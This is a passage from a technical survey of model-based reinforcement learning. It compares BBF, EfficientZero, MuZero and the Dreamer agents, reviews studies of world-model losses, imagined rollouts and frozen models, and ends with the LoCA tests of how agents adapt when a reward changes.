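BBF has the higher interquartile mean and mean, while EfficientZero has the higher median and beat the human score in more games (14, compared with 12 for BBF). As with Muesli and MuZero, the overall scores are similar but the scores in individual games can differ widely. EfficientZero scored 25,558 in Asterix, compared with 3,946 for BBF, while BBF scored 6,615 in Kangaroo, compared with 724 for EfficientZero. MuZero also scored far more than Muesli in Asterix, so search may be especially useful in that game, though neither comparison isolates the effect of search.

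BBF and EfficientZero had the same amount of experience, and Schwarzer and colleagues estimate that they trained on it about equally often. BBF needed much less computing power. A run took about ten hours on half a GPU and one processor core, while EfficientZero took about 8.5 hours on four GPUs and some 512 cores.

BBF gives some support to the auxiliary-signal view, since removing the SPR loss substantially lowered its score in an experiment with 15 runs. Schwarzer and colleagues point out that this appears to contradict Li and colleagues, who argued in 2022 that self-supervised losses do not improve reinforcement learning from pixels. Schwarzer and colleagues also call it striking that BBF and EfficientZero share almost the same loss when they otherwise work so differently.

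The prediction loss can't explain why BBF is so much better than SPR, because both agents have it. Other changes raised the interquartile mean from 0.337 to 1.045. *Reinforcement Learning* ranks BBF's ingredients by importance, with the larger network first, more frequent updates second and the prediction loss sixth. The good features BBF learns from the prediction loss are one reason for its performance, but probably not the main one.

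### The benchmark since BBF

In December 2024, the survey that ranked BBF's components still called it the best agent on Atari 100k. By July 2025, *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) listed EfficientZero V2 as the record holder. EfficientZero V2 is a 2024 successor to EfficientZero that uses tree search to select every action.

Researchers have continued to develop agents without search. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) combines BBF with MeanQ, an ensemble method. Over five runs, the combination averaged 1,204.5 in Alien, compared with 1,092.4 for BBF alone, and 291.9 in Amidar, compared with 214.1. The difference in Alien is small relative to the variation between runs.

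*NASDAQ* (2026) presents another Q-learning agent that learns dynamics. It scored 1,183 in Alien, ahead of SPR at 923 and close to the 1,118 of DreamerV3, which trains its policy on imagined rollouts. In Bank Heist it scored 35, compared with 180 for SPR and 398 for DreamerV3.

The lead on Atari 100k has therefore passed from an agent with search to one without it and back again. EfficientZero V2's record shows that an agent with search can achieve the best results at this data budget, but not that search produced them, because EfficientZero V2 and BBF also learn in different ways.

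## Dreamer: policies trained on imagined experience

SPR and BBF use their models only to compute a loss, and Muesli uses its model to look one step ahead. The Dreamer agents depend much more on their models during training. Their policies learn from imagined rollouts, which replace most of the real experience that a model-free agent would need. The agents don't roll the model forward when they act.

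Danijar Hafner and his co-workers have developed four generations of Dreamer, and most of the evidence concerns the third, DreamerV3. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) ran it on more than 150 tasks with the same settings. A later version of the paper appeared in Nature as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025). On 57 Atari games with 200 million frames each, DreamerV3's median score was 830 per cent of the human level, compared with 693 per cent for MuZero in the same table. Muesli had scored higher than either with the same number of frames. DreamerV3 was the first agent to find diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a hand-designed curriculum. Every training run found at least one, but at the end of training the agents still found diamonds in only 0.4 per cent of episodes.

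### How the world model learns

DreamerV3 summarises the past in a recurrent state h, a vector that it updates at every step. The update combines the previous recurrent state, the previous action and a second vector, z, which describes the previous observation. An encoder then produces a new z from the recurrent state and the new observation. A dynamics predictor tries to guess the same z from the recurrent state alone:

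$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t), \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$$

Here o is an observation, a is an action, and ∼ means that the network samples from a probability distribution. The symbol h is a vector here, not a function as in the MuZero formulas. Together, h and z make up the latent state s. Three more networks take s as input and predict the reward, whether the episode continues, and the observation. The decoder, which predicts the observation, has to reconstruct the whole image if the agent's observations are images.

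The training loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + L_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\, L_{\text{rep}}$$

The first part measures the errors of the reward, continuation and observation predictions. The other two compare the encoder's distribution q with the dynamics predictor's distribution p:

$$L_{\text{dyn}} = \max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}(\mathrm{sg}(q),\, p)\big), \qquad L_{\text{rep}} = \max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}(q,\, \mathrm{sg}(p))\big)$$

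The operator sg blocks the gradient, so L_dyn moves the dynamics predictor towards the encoder, and L_rep moves the encoder towards states that are easier to predict. Both terms stop affecting training once the divergence falls below 1. On its own, L_rep would push the encoder towards giving every screen the same z, a problem SPR also has to avoid. Reconstruction discourages this because the decoder can't redraw different screens from identical latent states.

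Unlike MuZero's model, Dreamer's learns to predict observations, so its training objective requires more than value equivalence. It also samples its next latent state, so the same action can have different imagined outcomes.

### Learning from imagined rollouts

To train its policy, DreamerV3 encodes sequences of stored experience and starts an imagined rollout from each resulting latent state. At each step, the policy network, called the actor, picks an action. The model then updates h, and the dynamics predictor supplies z in place of the encoder. Each rollout lasts fifteen steps, and the model predicts a reward at each one. A value network, called the critic, estimates how much reward will follow each state.

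The agent combines the rewards and the critic's estimates into a target called the λ-return. In the usual notation, this is

$$R_t^{\lambda} = r_t + \gamma c_t\big[(1-\lambda)\, v_{t+1} + \lambda R_{t+1}^{\lambda}\big], \qquad R_T^{\lambda} = v_T$$

where r is the predicted reward, v is the critic's estimate, and T is the end of the rollout. The flag c is 1 if the model predicts that the episode continues and 0 if it predicts that the episode ends. The agent computes the targets backwards from the last step. With λ at 0, each target would be a single reward plus the critic's estimate for the next state. With λ at 1, it would be all the remaining rewards in the rollout plus the critic's estimate at the end. DreamerV3 sets λ to 0.95, so for the first state in a rollout, nearly half the weight falls on the full 15-step return.

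The critic learns to predict these targets. The actor makes an imagined action more likely if the return exceeds the critic's estimate and less likely if it falls short. The actor also gets a small bonus for varying its choices.

DreamerV3's discount factor is 0.997, so if rewards arrive at a steady rate, only about 4 per cent of their discounted total falls within a fifteen-step rollout. In Atari, that rollout covers one second of play. The model predicts the immediate consequences of an action, but most of the estimated return comes from the critic. As with MuZero's search, a good result from the rollouts therefore depends on the value network as well as the model.

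DreamerV3's actor learns only from imagined sequences, but its critic also learns from replayed sequences and their real rewards, with a weight of 0.3 compared with 1 for the imagined ones. Hafner and colleagues nonetheless describe both as learning purely from imagined sequences. On Atari 100k, DreamerV3 trains on 128 replayed steps for every step it plays. Each replayed step starts a 15-step imagined rollout, so the actor learns from about 1,900 imagined steps for every step played.

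In the earlier two-step task, that much imagined experience would help a great deal if the model were accurate. A policy that goes right with probability 0.05 at each step goes right twice in one in 400 rollouts, but the agent could imagine hundreds of rollouts for each real episode, so the actor would soon learn from the reward of 5. With the flawed model, every rollout that goes right twice would have a predicted reward of 0, so the actor would learn to avoid the best route. The opposite error is easier to correct. If the model predicts a high reward for an action that doesn't earn one, the actor starts taking that action in the real environment, and the agent collects data that contradict the prediction.

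### Acting without rollouts

DreamerV3 chooses actions the same way when gathering training data and at test time. It updates its recurrent state, encodes the latest observation and samples an action from the actor. The encoder and the recurrent update belong to the world model, so the trained agent relies on the model's features, including its memory of earlier observations. But the agent doesn't use the dynamics predictor, the reward predictor, the decoder or the critic to choose actions, so deleting them after training wouldn't change its behaviour.

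DreamerV3's model therefore does only the first two of the four jobs, shaping the features and producing training targets. DreamerV3 has no search to switch off, so Hamrick and colleagues' tests can't separate the two contributions. Researchers have instead changed the losses that train the features, or frozen part of the agent while the rest kept learning.

### Which losses the features need

Hafner and colleagues tested two altered versions of DreamerV3 on 14 varied tasks. One stopped the reward and value gradients from shaping the latent state, and the other stopped the reconstruction gradients from doing so. The agent's performance depended mostly on the reconstruction gradients, and the reward and value gradients improved it further on only some tasks. They report these results as learning curves, without a summary number. They contrast DreamerV3 with most earlier agents, including MuZero,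 which learn their features mainly from rewards and values.

Both versions still trained their actors on imagined rollouts, so the result doesn't mean that the model is only an auxiliary signal. If the latent state leaves out the ball in Pong, the actor has worse features and also trains in rollouts without a ball. Either problem could lower the score.

Earlier evidence that predicting images helps came from *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* (Babaeizadeh, Saffar and colleagues, 2020). This Google study compared several designs for models that learn from images, in agents that use the models to plan actions. Agents performed much better when their models predicted future images than when they predicted only rewards. Performance was also more closely related to accuracy in predicting images than to accuracy in predicting rewards. Many other design choices, such as whether to predict in a latent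 space, made little difference.

Some of these differences came from exploration. When Babaeizadeh and colleagues trained the models on the same data, some designs that had scored poorly did as well as the best. A better model had helped the agent gather better data, which improved the model further. The same could have happened in the DreamerV3 ablation, since each version of the agent collected its own experience.

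### Models that don't reconstruct observations

Reconstruction forces the latent state to retain information about the observation, but it may also fill that state with irrelevant detail. *MuDreamer* (2024) removes the reconstruction loss from Dreamer and trains the model partly to predict the value of a state and the action that led to it. Hauri and Zenke (2026) report in *Dreamer-CDP* that MuDreamer performed about as well as Dreamer on Atari and simulated control tasks, and better when the tasks had natural images in the background.

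MuDreamer did worse on Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft in which the agent has to collect resources and make tools. Hauri and Zenke suggest that actions carry too little information there to train the model well. Their own agent, Dreamer-CDP, replaces reconstruction with a prediction of the next observation's features. An encoder turns that observation into a vector e, and a small network g predicts the vector from the recurrent state:

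$$\hat e_{t+1} = g(h_{t+1}), \qquad L_{\text{CDP}} = -\sum_t \cos\big(\mathrm{sg}(e_{t+1}),\, \hat e_{t+1}\big)$$

The recurrent state already includes the last action, so the loss trains the model to predict that action's effects. The loss closely resembles the SPR loss and blocks the gradient through the target for the same reason. Hauri and Zenke also gave the predictors a higher learning rate than the encoder so that the predictors could adapt quickly enough as the features changed.

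The researchers trained Dreamer-CDP on Crafter for a million steps, with seven runs, and also tested versions with parts of the training removed. Crafter's score gives more credit for reaching rare achievements than for repeating common ones.

| Agent | Crafter score (%) |
|---|---|
| Dreamer-CDP | 16.2 |
| DreamerV3, published result | 14.5 |
| Dreamer-CDP without reward gradients | 12.7 |
| MuDreamer | 7.3 |
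| Dreamer-CDP without L_dyn and L_rep | 6.3 |
| DreamerPro, published result | 4.7 |
| Dreamer-CDP without the feature-prediction loss | 3.2 |

DreamerPro, another version of Dreamer that doesn't reconstruct images, learns by predicting how an image and an altered copy of it would be grouped with other images.

The last row is the most useful for interpreting the DreamerV3 ablation, because Dreamer-CDP without the feature-prediction loss is equivalent to DreamerV3 without reconstruction. That agent barely learned the task, but the complete Dreamer-CDP matched DreamerV3 without predicting pixels. Dreamer therefore seems to need some loss that keeps rich information about observations in the latent state, but on Crafter that loss doesn't have to be reconstruction. Feature prediction was also not enough by itself, since removing the two losses that align the encoder with the dynamics predictor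 cut the score to 6.3.

Dreamer-CDP scored 16.2 on this measure and DreamerV3 scored 14.5, but the difference was not statistically significant. Dreamer-CDP's average total reward was 9.8, compared with the published DreamerV3 result of 11.7. Dreamer-CDP may have reached rare achievements more often while collecting less reward overall.

Reconstruction did better in a comparison that trained the model without task rewards. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared DreamerV3's reconstruction loss with two alternatives that trained the latent state to match encoded features. The agents explored using 24 artificial rewards, such as rewards for novelty or surprise. The study then evaluated policies for real tasks before they had practised those tasks in the environment.

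DreamerV3 with reconstruction generally scored higher than the alternatives, especially when the agent learned from images, though one alternative transferred well when the agent received joint measurements. In Craftax, a faster implementation of Crafter, the best combination reached 51 per cent of the score of an agent trained on the task itself. Keller and colleagues caution that the three versions differed in more than one loss, but their results suggest that the best way to train the features depends on the observations and the data. This could explain why no replacement for reconstruction works best everywhere.

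### What happens when the model stops learning

Researchers can test the imagined experience itself by training a policy in a fixed model and measuring how well it performs in the real environment. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) did this with DreamerV3 and four other agents that train policies on imagined experience. DIAMOND predicts images with a diffusion model, Simulus predicts image tokens, and TWISTER and STORM predict latent states with transformers. After training each agent normally, Lu and colleagues froze its model and trained a new policy inside it from scratch, using the agent's own learning method.

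In a separate experiment, they froze the model partway through or at the end of the normal training budget and let everything else continue for at least another half of that budget. The agent still played in the real environment and updated its policy, but its model no longer learned from the new data. Pong scores run from −21 to 21.

| Agent | After normal training | New policy in frozen model | Longer training, model updated | Longer training, model frozen at the end of the normal budget |
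|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 | 1.0 | −21.0 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 | 20.8 | 11.4 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 | 21.0 | 8.8 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 | 14.8 | 18.9 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 | 20.4 | 20.0 |

All five new policies did much worse than the original agents, even though they trained in the models that had helped produce those agents. For DreamerV3, the same thing happened in 23 of the 26 Atari 100k games. Its score in Ms. Pac-Man fell from 2,954 to 419, and in Boxing from 82.7 to −0.7. The drop was small in Breakout, from 8.6 to 7.4, and the new policy did slightly better than the original in Krull.

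DreamerV3's result in the longer experiment is more surprising, because its actor had already learned to play when the model stopped updating. Further training then made it lose nearly every point, probably because the actor changed in ways that earned reward in the model but failed in the real game. The frozen model couldn't learn from those failures. Lu and colleagues suggest that such models mainly produce useful extra data near the current policy. If so, the agent could improve in small steps while new experience kept correcting the model.

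This explanation doesn't fit all five agents. Simulus scored higher with a frozen model than with an updated one, and STORM's score barely changed when its model froze at the end of the normal budget. STORM did much worse when its model froze halfway through that budget, scoring −7.2 at the end. Lu and colleagues therefore conclude that continued updating explains only part of the gap. They had only one training run per agent, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

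More training in a fixed model can also make a policy harder to adapt later. Keller and colleagues found that additional policy training in imagination sometimes improved an agent's first attempts at Craftax but slowed its learning once it began practising the task. The policy had become better suited to the model's existing predictions and less able to learn from new experience.

### How accurate the imagined experience is

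A poor policy trained in a frozen model is indirect evidence about the model's accuracy, since one exploitable error can ruin training. Lu and colleagues also inspected the imagined games. They took a policy that another algorithm had trained in real Pong, let it choose actions inside each model, and looked for mistakes in the generated screens. The ball sometimes disappeared from the screens DreamerV3's model generated. Other models showed the ball reversing direction for no reason or failed to move the paddle correctly.

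The agents' original policies produced rollouts that looked consistent, so the models seemed to work better with the policies they had trained alongside. This resembles He and colleagues' finding that each MuZero model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage of training. However, Lu and colleagues judged the rollouts by eye and didn't measure how the errors changed with an action's probability.

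Reconstruction may contribute to these mistakes because the Pong ball covers very few pixels. A model can reconstruct nearly the whole screen correctly and still lose the object that determines the score. Lu and colleagues added a loss that gave the ball's pixels extra weight and trained the models on a fixed set of recorded games. They then trained new policies on the images each model generated. For DreamerV3's model, the average score over three runs rose from −19.2 to −13.4, but the policy was still far from playing well.

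*Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte, 2026) measured DreamerV3's prediction errors in randomly generated mazes, where agents saw only the nearby squares and had to remember where the coloured targets were. DreamerV3 made large errors in new 15×15 mazes. The researchers then let the agent continue training during each test episode, with half of each batch coming from that episode and half from old training data.

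The divergence between the predicted and encoded latent states fell from 114.6 to 66.0, and the agent's score rose from 46.2 to 185.0. In 9×9 mazes, where DreamerV3 already performed well, the score hardly changed. A better model can evidently be very useful when the agent has to remember a new environment. But the extra training also changed the recurrent features and the policy, so better imagined experience may account for only part of the gain. Unlike standard DreamerV3, this agent also uses its model to update the policy during the test.

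He and colleagues related the errors in MuZero's model to how likely the agent was to choose each action sequence, but none of these studies does this for Dreamer. Burchi and colleagues tested unfamiliar mazes rather than unfamiliar actions in a familiar situation. The frozen-model experiments make it likely that DreamerV3's model has serious errors outside the agent's usual policy, but they don't give a comparable estimate of how fast accuracy falls as actions become rarer.

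### Dreamer 4: adding imagined experience to fixed features

The fourth generation of Dreamer makes it easier to separate the role of features from the role of experience. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) asked it to obtain diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recordings of human play, without practising in the game. The recordings total 2,500 hours, according to *Reinforcement Learning*. A successful attempt takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

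Training has three phases. In the first, a transformer learns to predict how the video continues after each action. In the second, the researchers add a policy output that learns to imitate the recorded players and a reward output that learns to predict task rewards. They also keep training the model on video prediction so it doesn't forget what it learned in the first phase.

In the third phase, the policy trains by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts. It starts from the imitation policy, and the loss includes a penalty for moving too far from a frozen copy of that policy. A new value output learns from λ-returns, as in DreamerV3. Only the policy and value outputs change, while the transformer stays frozen.

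The policy therefore uses the same features before and after the third phase, so any improvement must come from the additional training. Hafner and colleagues report that imitation worked better with the world model's features than without them, and that training in imagination improved the agent further. The complete Dreamer 4 agent was the first to obtain diamonds after learning only from recorded data. Training the whole transformer during the third phase helped only slightly more. The model thus provided both useful features and useful training experience, and the experience helped even when the features stayed fixed.

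The comparison still doesn't show how much of the gain required a model. Imitation copies the players' actions whether or not they led to a reward, whereas the third phase trains the policy to earn more reward. A model-free method that learned from the recorded rewards, using the same frozen features, might also have beaten imitation. Measuring the value of imagination more precisely would require comparing Dreamer 4 with such an agent.

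Dreamer 4's policy had several advantages over the Pong policy that may explain why it succeeded in a frozen model. It started from competent human behaviour and stayed close to it, much as MuZero's policy prior keeps the search near familiar actions, whereas the Pong policy started from scratch. Dreamer 4's model had also learned from a large and varied set of recordings, while the Pong model had seen only 100,000 steps of a single agent's play. *Reinforcement Learning* attributes Dreamer 4's ability to train entirely in imagination to its more expressive model and its larger, more diverse data. The experiments don't show how much each difference matters.

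### Imagined or replayed experience

An agent can also learn more from limited data by replaying them many times. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) argued in *When to Use Parametric Models in Reinforcement Learning?* that a buffer of stored experience already works like a simple model. For a state and action the agent has encountered, the buffer contains the reward and next state that followed. It has no information about other actions, but it makes no prediction errors.

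Some agents use a learned model only to generate extra transitions from states they have already visited, then learn from these transitions with a model-free method. Van Hasselt and colleagues expected replaying stored experience to work at least as well here, under suitable conditions. They tested this on Atari with a version of the model-free agent Rainbow that replayed its data more intensively. This version learned more from limited play than SimPLe, an agent that trained its policy inside a learned video model.

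Hafner and colleagues later reported a mean Atari 100k score of 125 per cent of the human level for DreamerV3, compared with 33 per cent for SimPLe and 62 per cent for SPR, which learns from replay. But BBF, another replay-based agent, has since reached 225 per cent, so imagined rollouts are not necessary for good performance with this amount of data. These agents also differ in network size, features and training methods, so their scores don't show whether imagination or replay is better when everything else is equal.

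In Dreamer's imagined rollouts, the current actor chooses every action, whereas stored sequences record what happened after actions chosen by older policies. The actor can therefore practise new combinations of actions without first trying them in the environment. Whether this helps depends on how well the model predicts the results of combinations that aren't in the data.

Young, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, explain when experience generated by a learned model should help more than replay alone. A value network can also generalise to new situations, so the advantage of a model isn't obvious. They proved that learning a model first can narrow down the possible value functions more than learning values directly from the same data. In experiments, they used environments that had many possible situations but were made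 up of simple, separate parts. Agents that learned from model-generated experience did better there than agents that used only replay, even after the researchers controlled for other differences between the agents as far as possible.

For example, suppose a room has ten switches, each controlling one light, and the agent is rewarded for turning on all ten lights. The lights have 1,024 possible combinations. If a model learns that each switch affects only its own light, it can predict the result of a press in any combination, including ones the agent has never seen. A replay buffer contains only the combinations the agent has visited. A value network might estimate values for the others, but it has to learn how far every combination is from the reward, which is harder than learning what one switch does.

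Minecraft has some of the same structure. Breaking a block works much the same way wherever the block is, while the number of possible landscapes is enormous. Model-based generalisation may therefore be one reason Dreamer performs well there. A direct test would keep Dreamer's world-model losses but train its actor and critic only on replayed latent states, then compare that agent with the normal one. The Dreamer studies described here don't include that comparison, so we don't know how much of the benefit comes from imagined experience.

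## Whether MuZero and Dreamer adapt when one part of the task changes

Scores on a fixed task can't show how much of Dreamer's or MuZero's performance depends on the model's predictions. The local change adaptation (LoCA) test is meant to measure this by changing the task after training. Van Seijen and colleagues used it in the maze experiment, where they cut the reward at the west exit and let the agent experience the change only near that exit. Researchers have since run versions of the test on MuZero, DreamerV2 and PlaNet, a forerunner of Dreamer that searches over action sequences in its model at every step.

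### The two exits in numbers

With a discount factor of 0.97, walking west from a square twelve moves from both exits is initially worth 2.86, twice as much as walking east. When the west reward drops to 1, walking west is worth only 0.72, so the agent should go east. The better direction changes from west to east wherever the distances to the two exits differ by less than 23 moves, which is almost everywhere in the maze. On the remaining squares, heading for the closer exit is better both before and after the change.

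A planner with an accurate model should turn east on its first attempt, while a model-free agent that learns only from its latest moves still stores a value of about 2.86 for walking west.

Van Seijen and colleagues measure how long an agent takes to change its route by adding up its failures in the tests that start near the middle. The regret is

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} (1 - f_i)\,\Delta$$

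where f is the fraction of episodes in test i in which the agent reaches the east exit in time, and Δ is the number of training steps between tests. The LoCA regret is this sum for an agent that has already learned the original task and experienced the change near the west exit. Suppose the tests are 500 steps apart and an agent succeeds in none of the episodes in the first test, 40 per cent in the second, 80 per cent in the third and all of them from then on. Its regret is (1 + 0.6 + 0.2) × 500 = 900 steps. An agent that turns east at once has a regret of zero.

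### MuZero on Mountain Car

Van Seijen and colleagues tested MuZero on a version of Mountain Car with two goals. The car earned a reward of 4 for reaching the top of the hill and 2 for nearly stopping at the bottom. Near the top, every action pushed the car to the right, so it couldn't escape. After 200,000 steps, they cut the hilltop reward to 1 and gave the agent 5,000 steps of experience near the top. They then let it train everywhere for 40,000 steps. They compared MuZero with Sarsa(λ), the model-free method they had used in the maze.

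The researchers varied the number of steps for which MuZero unrolled its model in training, and the share of random noise in the policy prior at the root of its search. They also measured the regret of agents pretrained only on a version of the task with shuffled actions, which gave the agents no useful knowledge of how the car moves.

| Agent | Regret without useful pretraining | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
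| Sarsa(λ) | 12,550 | 7,300 |
| MuZero, 3-step unroll, noise 0.1 | 20,860 | 5,930 |
| MuZero, 3-step unroll, noise 0.2 | 15,210 | 2,240 |
| MuZero, 3-step unroll, noise 0.4 | 19,420 | 4,350 |
| MuZero, 5-step unroll, noise 0.1 | 14,450 | 6,120 |
| MuZero, 5-step unroll, noise 0.2 | 12,160 | 2,460 |
| MuZero, 5-step unroll, noise 0.4 | 13,570 | 4,660 |

At its best setting, MuZero had less than a third of Sarsa's LoCA regret, but its regret was still well above zero on a very simple task. With noise at 0.1, its advantage over Sarsa was small compared with the variation between runs. Raising the noise to 0.2 more than halved MuZero's regret. This suggests that the policy prior was part of the problem, since it would still favour the hilltop after the change. But noise also makes the training data more varied, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. With noise at 0.6 or more, MuZero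 no longer learned the right policy.

Doubling the search from 50 to 100 simulations made little difference, which is not surprising because the car needs roughly 80 to 120 steps to reach either goal from the test area. Each simulation adds one node to the search tree, so a search with 50 simulations can extend at most 50 steps ahead. It couldn't reach the hilltop even if the model predicted the new reward perfectly. MuZero had to rely on its value network for everything beyond the tree.

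In the maze, an agent can use a perfect model at every step and still walk the wrong way. Suppose it searches five moves ahead and then uses a value network that it trained before the change. After five moves west, it is seven moves from the exit, and the old value of that position is 4 × 0.97⁶, or 3.33. Discounted over the five moves, this comes to 2.86, exactly the old value of going west, so the agent still goes west.

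### Models that depend on the old policy

Van Seijen and colleagues suggest that MuZero may adapt slowly because parts of it are on-policy, meaning that their predictions depend on how the agent usually behaves. They tested this idea in the maze with models that predict where the agent will be one, two or five steps after an action. Only the two-step and five-step predictions depend on the agent's usual policy, because that policy chooses every action after the first.

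For example, an agent that normally walks west might take one step east to explore and then four steps west, ending three squares west of where it started. A five-step model learns this position as the result of going east, so it can't represent the plan of continuing to the east exit.

| Model | Regret without pretraining | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 42,980 | 1,680 |
| Two steps | 40,250 | 24,870 |
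| Five steps | 34,510 | 34,770 |

The five-step model learned the single task fastest but adapted worst when the task changed. Faster learning on one task can therefore come with less of the flexibility that a model should provide.

The comparison with MuZero is loose, though, because MuZero's dynamics function takes every action in a sequence as input, so it can in principle predict the result of walking steadily east. Its value network is more obviously on-policy, because it estimates future reward under the agent's usual behaviour. Van Seijen and colleagues offer the maze result only as a possible explanation and say they would need more experiments to identify the cause.

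Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, propose a more specific cause. When MuZero trains its value network on an old game, the target includes a stored value estimate that the search produced during that game. The agent doesn't update this estimate, so while the agent is confined to the hilltop, its targets for states elsewhere in the task still reflect the old reward.

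MuZero Reanalyze replaces the stored value targets with fresh ones (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), which should reduce this problem. A lower value near the hilltop could then spread backwards through successive searches if the model and value network had learned the new reward correctly.

### A pass-or-fail version of the test

Wan and colleagues also argue that a LoCA regret above zero is hard to interpret. The regret measures learning after the agent regains access to the whole environment, when model-free agents can relearn the route too. Better features or exploration could speed up that relearning. MuZero's lower regret on Mountain Car is therefore weak evidence of planning, particularly because MuZero differed from Sarsa in its network and its use of stored games as well as its model.

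The revised test keeps the same three phases: training on the original task (phase 1), training only around the changed reward (phase 2) and training everywhere on the changed task (phase 3). The experimenters measure the average return throughout and compare it with that of the best policy. An agent passes if it performs close to the optimum in phase 1 and again in phase 2, before it has any new experience outside the changed area. If it never masters the original task, the test is inconclusive. Phase 3 helps show whether an agent that failed can learn the changed task at all.

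Wan and colleagues first tried this on three simple agents in a maze where a quarter of the moves went in a random direction. Two had the same kind of one-step model and differed only in how they planned. At each step, one updated the value of a random square and the other updated the value of its current square. The third used a two-step model that depended on its policy. All three learned the original task about equally well, but only the agent that updated random squares passed phase 2.

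The agent that updated only its current square failed even though its one-step model could represent the change correctly. In phase 2, it never updated the values of squares outside the changed area. During tests, it mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing. Model-free Sarsa(λ) earned more by continuing to the west exit and collecting the reduced reward of 1.

### PlaNet and DreamerV2

PlaNet never solved Mountain Car, probably because the goals were too many steps away, so Van Seijen and colleagues couldn't measure its regret. Wan and colleagues used an easier task, Reacher, in which the agent sees images of a two-jointed arm and has to move the arm's tip to a target and hold it there. They placed two targets in opposite corners, with rewards of 4 and 2, and later cut the larger reward to 1. During phase 2, the arm couldn't leave the area around the target whose reward had changed.

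PlaNet and DreamerV2 learned the original task but failed phase 2. DreamerV2 trained for a million steps in phase 1 and still failed after another 500,000 in phase 2. Wan and colleagues searched over the main training settings and found none that worked.

The experimenters suspected that the main problem was the replay buffer from which both agents train their models, so they tested two versions of each agent. In one, the agent kept all its old data when the reward changed. In the other, they emptied the buffer at the start of each phase and refilled it with 50 episodes of random actions. Neither version adapted, and maps of the predicted rewards showed different errors in the two cases.

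With the old data still in the buffer, the model overestimated the reward at the changed target. Suppose a model learns by minimising squared error, and a share p of its stored visits to that target date from before the change. The reward was 4 before the change and 1 after, so the model's best prediction is 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p. If half the visits are old, it predicts 2.5, which is still higher than the reward of 2 at the other target. From a point equally far from both targets, planning with this model selects the better one only when fewer than a third of the stored visits are old.

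With the buffer emptied, the model predicted the new reward correctly but made large errors everywhere else. The agent could gather data only near the changed target, and training on those data overwrote what the network had learned about other places. This is catastrophic forgetting, a common problem when neural networks train on new data without revisiting the old.

The version that kept its old data also did poorly in phase 3, when it could visit both targets again. DreamerV2 stayed stuck on the worse target even after much longer training. Since it didn't recover even with direct experience of the better target, its problem went beyond failing to plan a route from local information.

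### A buffer that forgets locally

Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, found a way to remove the outdated data and keep the rest. An ordinary buffer deletes its oldest entry when it is full. Their buffer deletes the oldest entry near each new one, once there are enough entries nearby. In the maze, new visits to the west exit would replace old ones, while the records from the middle and the east would stay.

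To decide which states are neighbours, the agent first explores at random and trains a small network to place states close together if they are one action apart. PlaNet and DreamerV2 learn from sequences, and deleting single entries would leave gaps, so Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues kept the sequences whole and excluded the outdated rewards from the reward loss.

With this buffer, both agents came close to the best possible return in phase 2 on Reacher, averaged over ten runs. DreamerV2 also succeeded when the targets moved to new positions in every episode. Its reward predictions show why:

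| DreamerV2's buffer | Predicted reward at the changed target (true value 1) | Other target |
|---|---|---|
| Large, ordinary | About 2.5 | – |
| Small, ordinary | About 1 | Forgotten |
| Local forgetting | About 1 | Remembered |

Deep Dyna-Q, a simpler agent that trains a value network on transitions from a learned model, showed the same conflict between outdated data and forgetting. In a small grid world, versions with very large ordinary buffers came close to the best return in phase 2 as new rewards began to outnumber old ones. They then got worse as data from the changed area displaced the rest. Only the version with local forgetting stayed near the best return.

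The remedy has limits. Reaching a Reacher target takes about 25 actions on average, far fewer than reaching a Mountain Car goal, so the test requires only modest planning. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues changed only rewards, and used tasks in which the agent could learn which states are close together by exploring randomly. If the layout changed, the agent would have to relearn those distances.

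*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) achieved faster adaptation by dividing the reward model into parts. The agent groups states by reward and uses a separate reward output for each group. When it detects an unfamiliar reward, it discards the old data for that group and retrains only that group's output. PlaNet and Dreamer adapted much faster this way than with local forgetting, while the ordinary versions still failed. The results were similar when the rewards were noisy and when movement near the changed target became unreliable. But the method suits this test particularly well, because the states fall into just three groups: the two targets and everywhere else.

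### Other kinds of change

*Mars* (2024) tested DreamerV3 agents trained in Crafter on altered versions of the game. Their average reward fell from 11.5 in the original to 5.3 with changed terrain, and to 1.2 when the survival rules and task requirements changed as well. This shows how brittle the trained agent is, but unlike LoCA, the test didn't first update the agent's model in one area and then check its behaviour in another.

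*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) reports better results when a DreamerV3-based agent keeps training after the change. The agent took about 10,000 steps to adjust to an isolated change in the dynamics of a real model car, and about 40,000 to move from a simulated car to the real one. It gathered experience under the new conditions, as agents do in LoCA's phase 3, so a model-free agent might also have adapted, if more slowly. The study leaves changes of reward to future work.

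### What a failure shows

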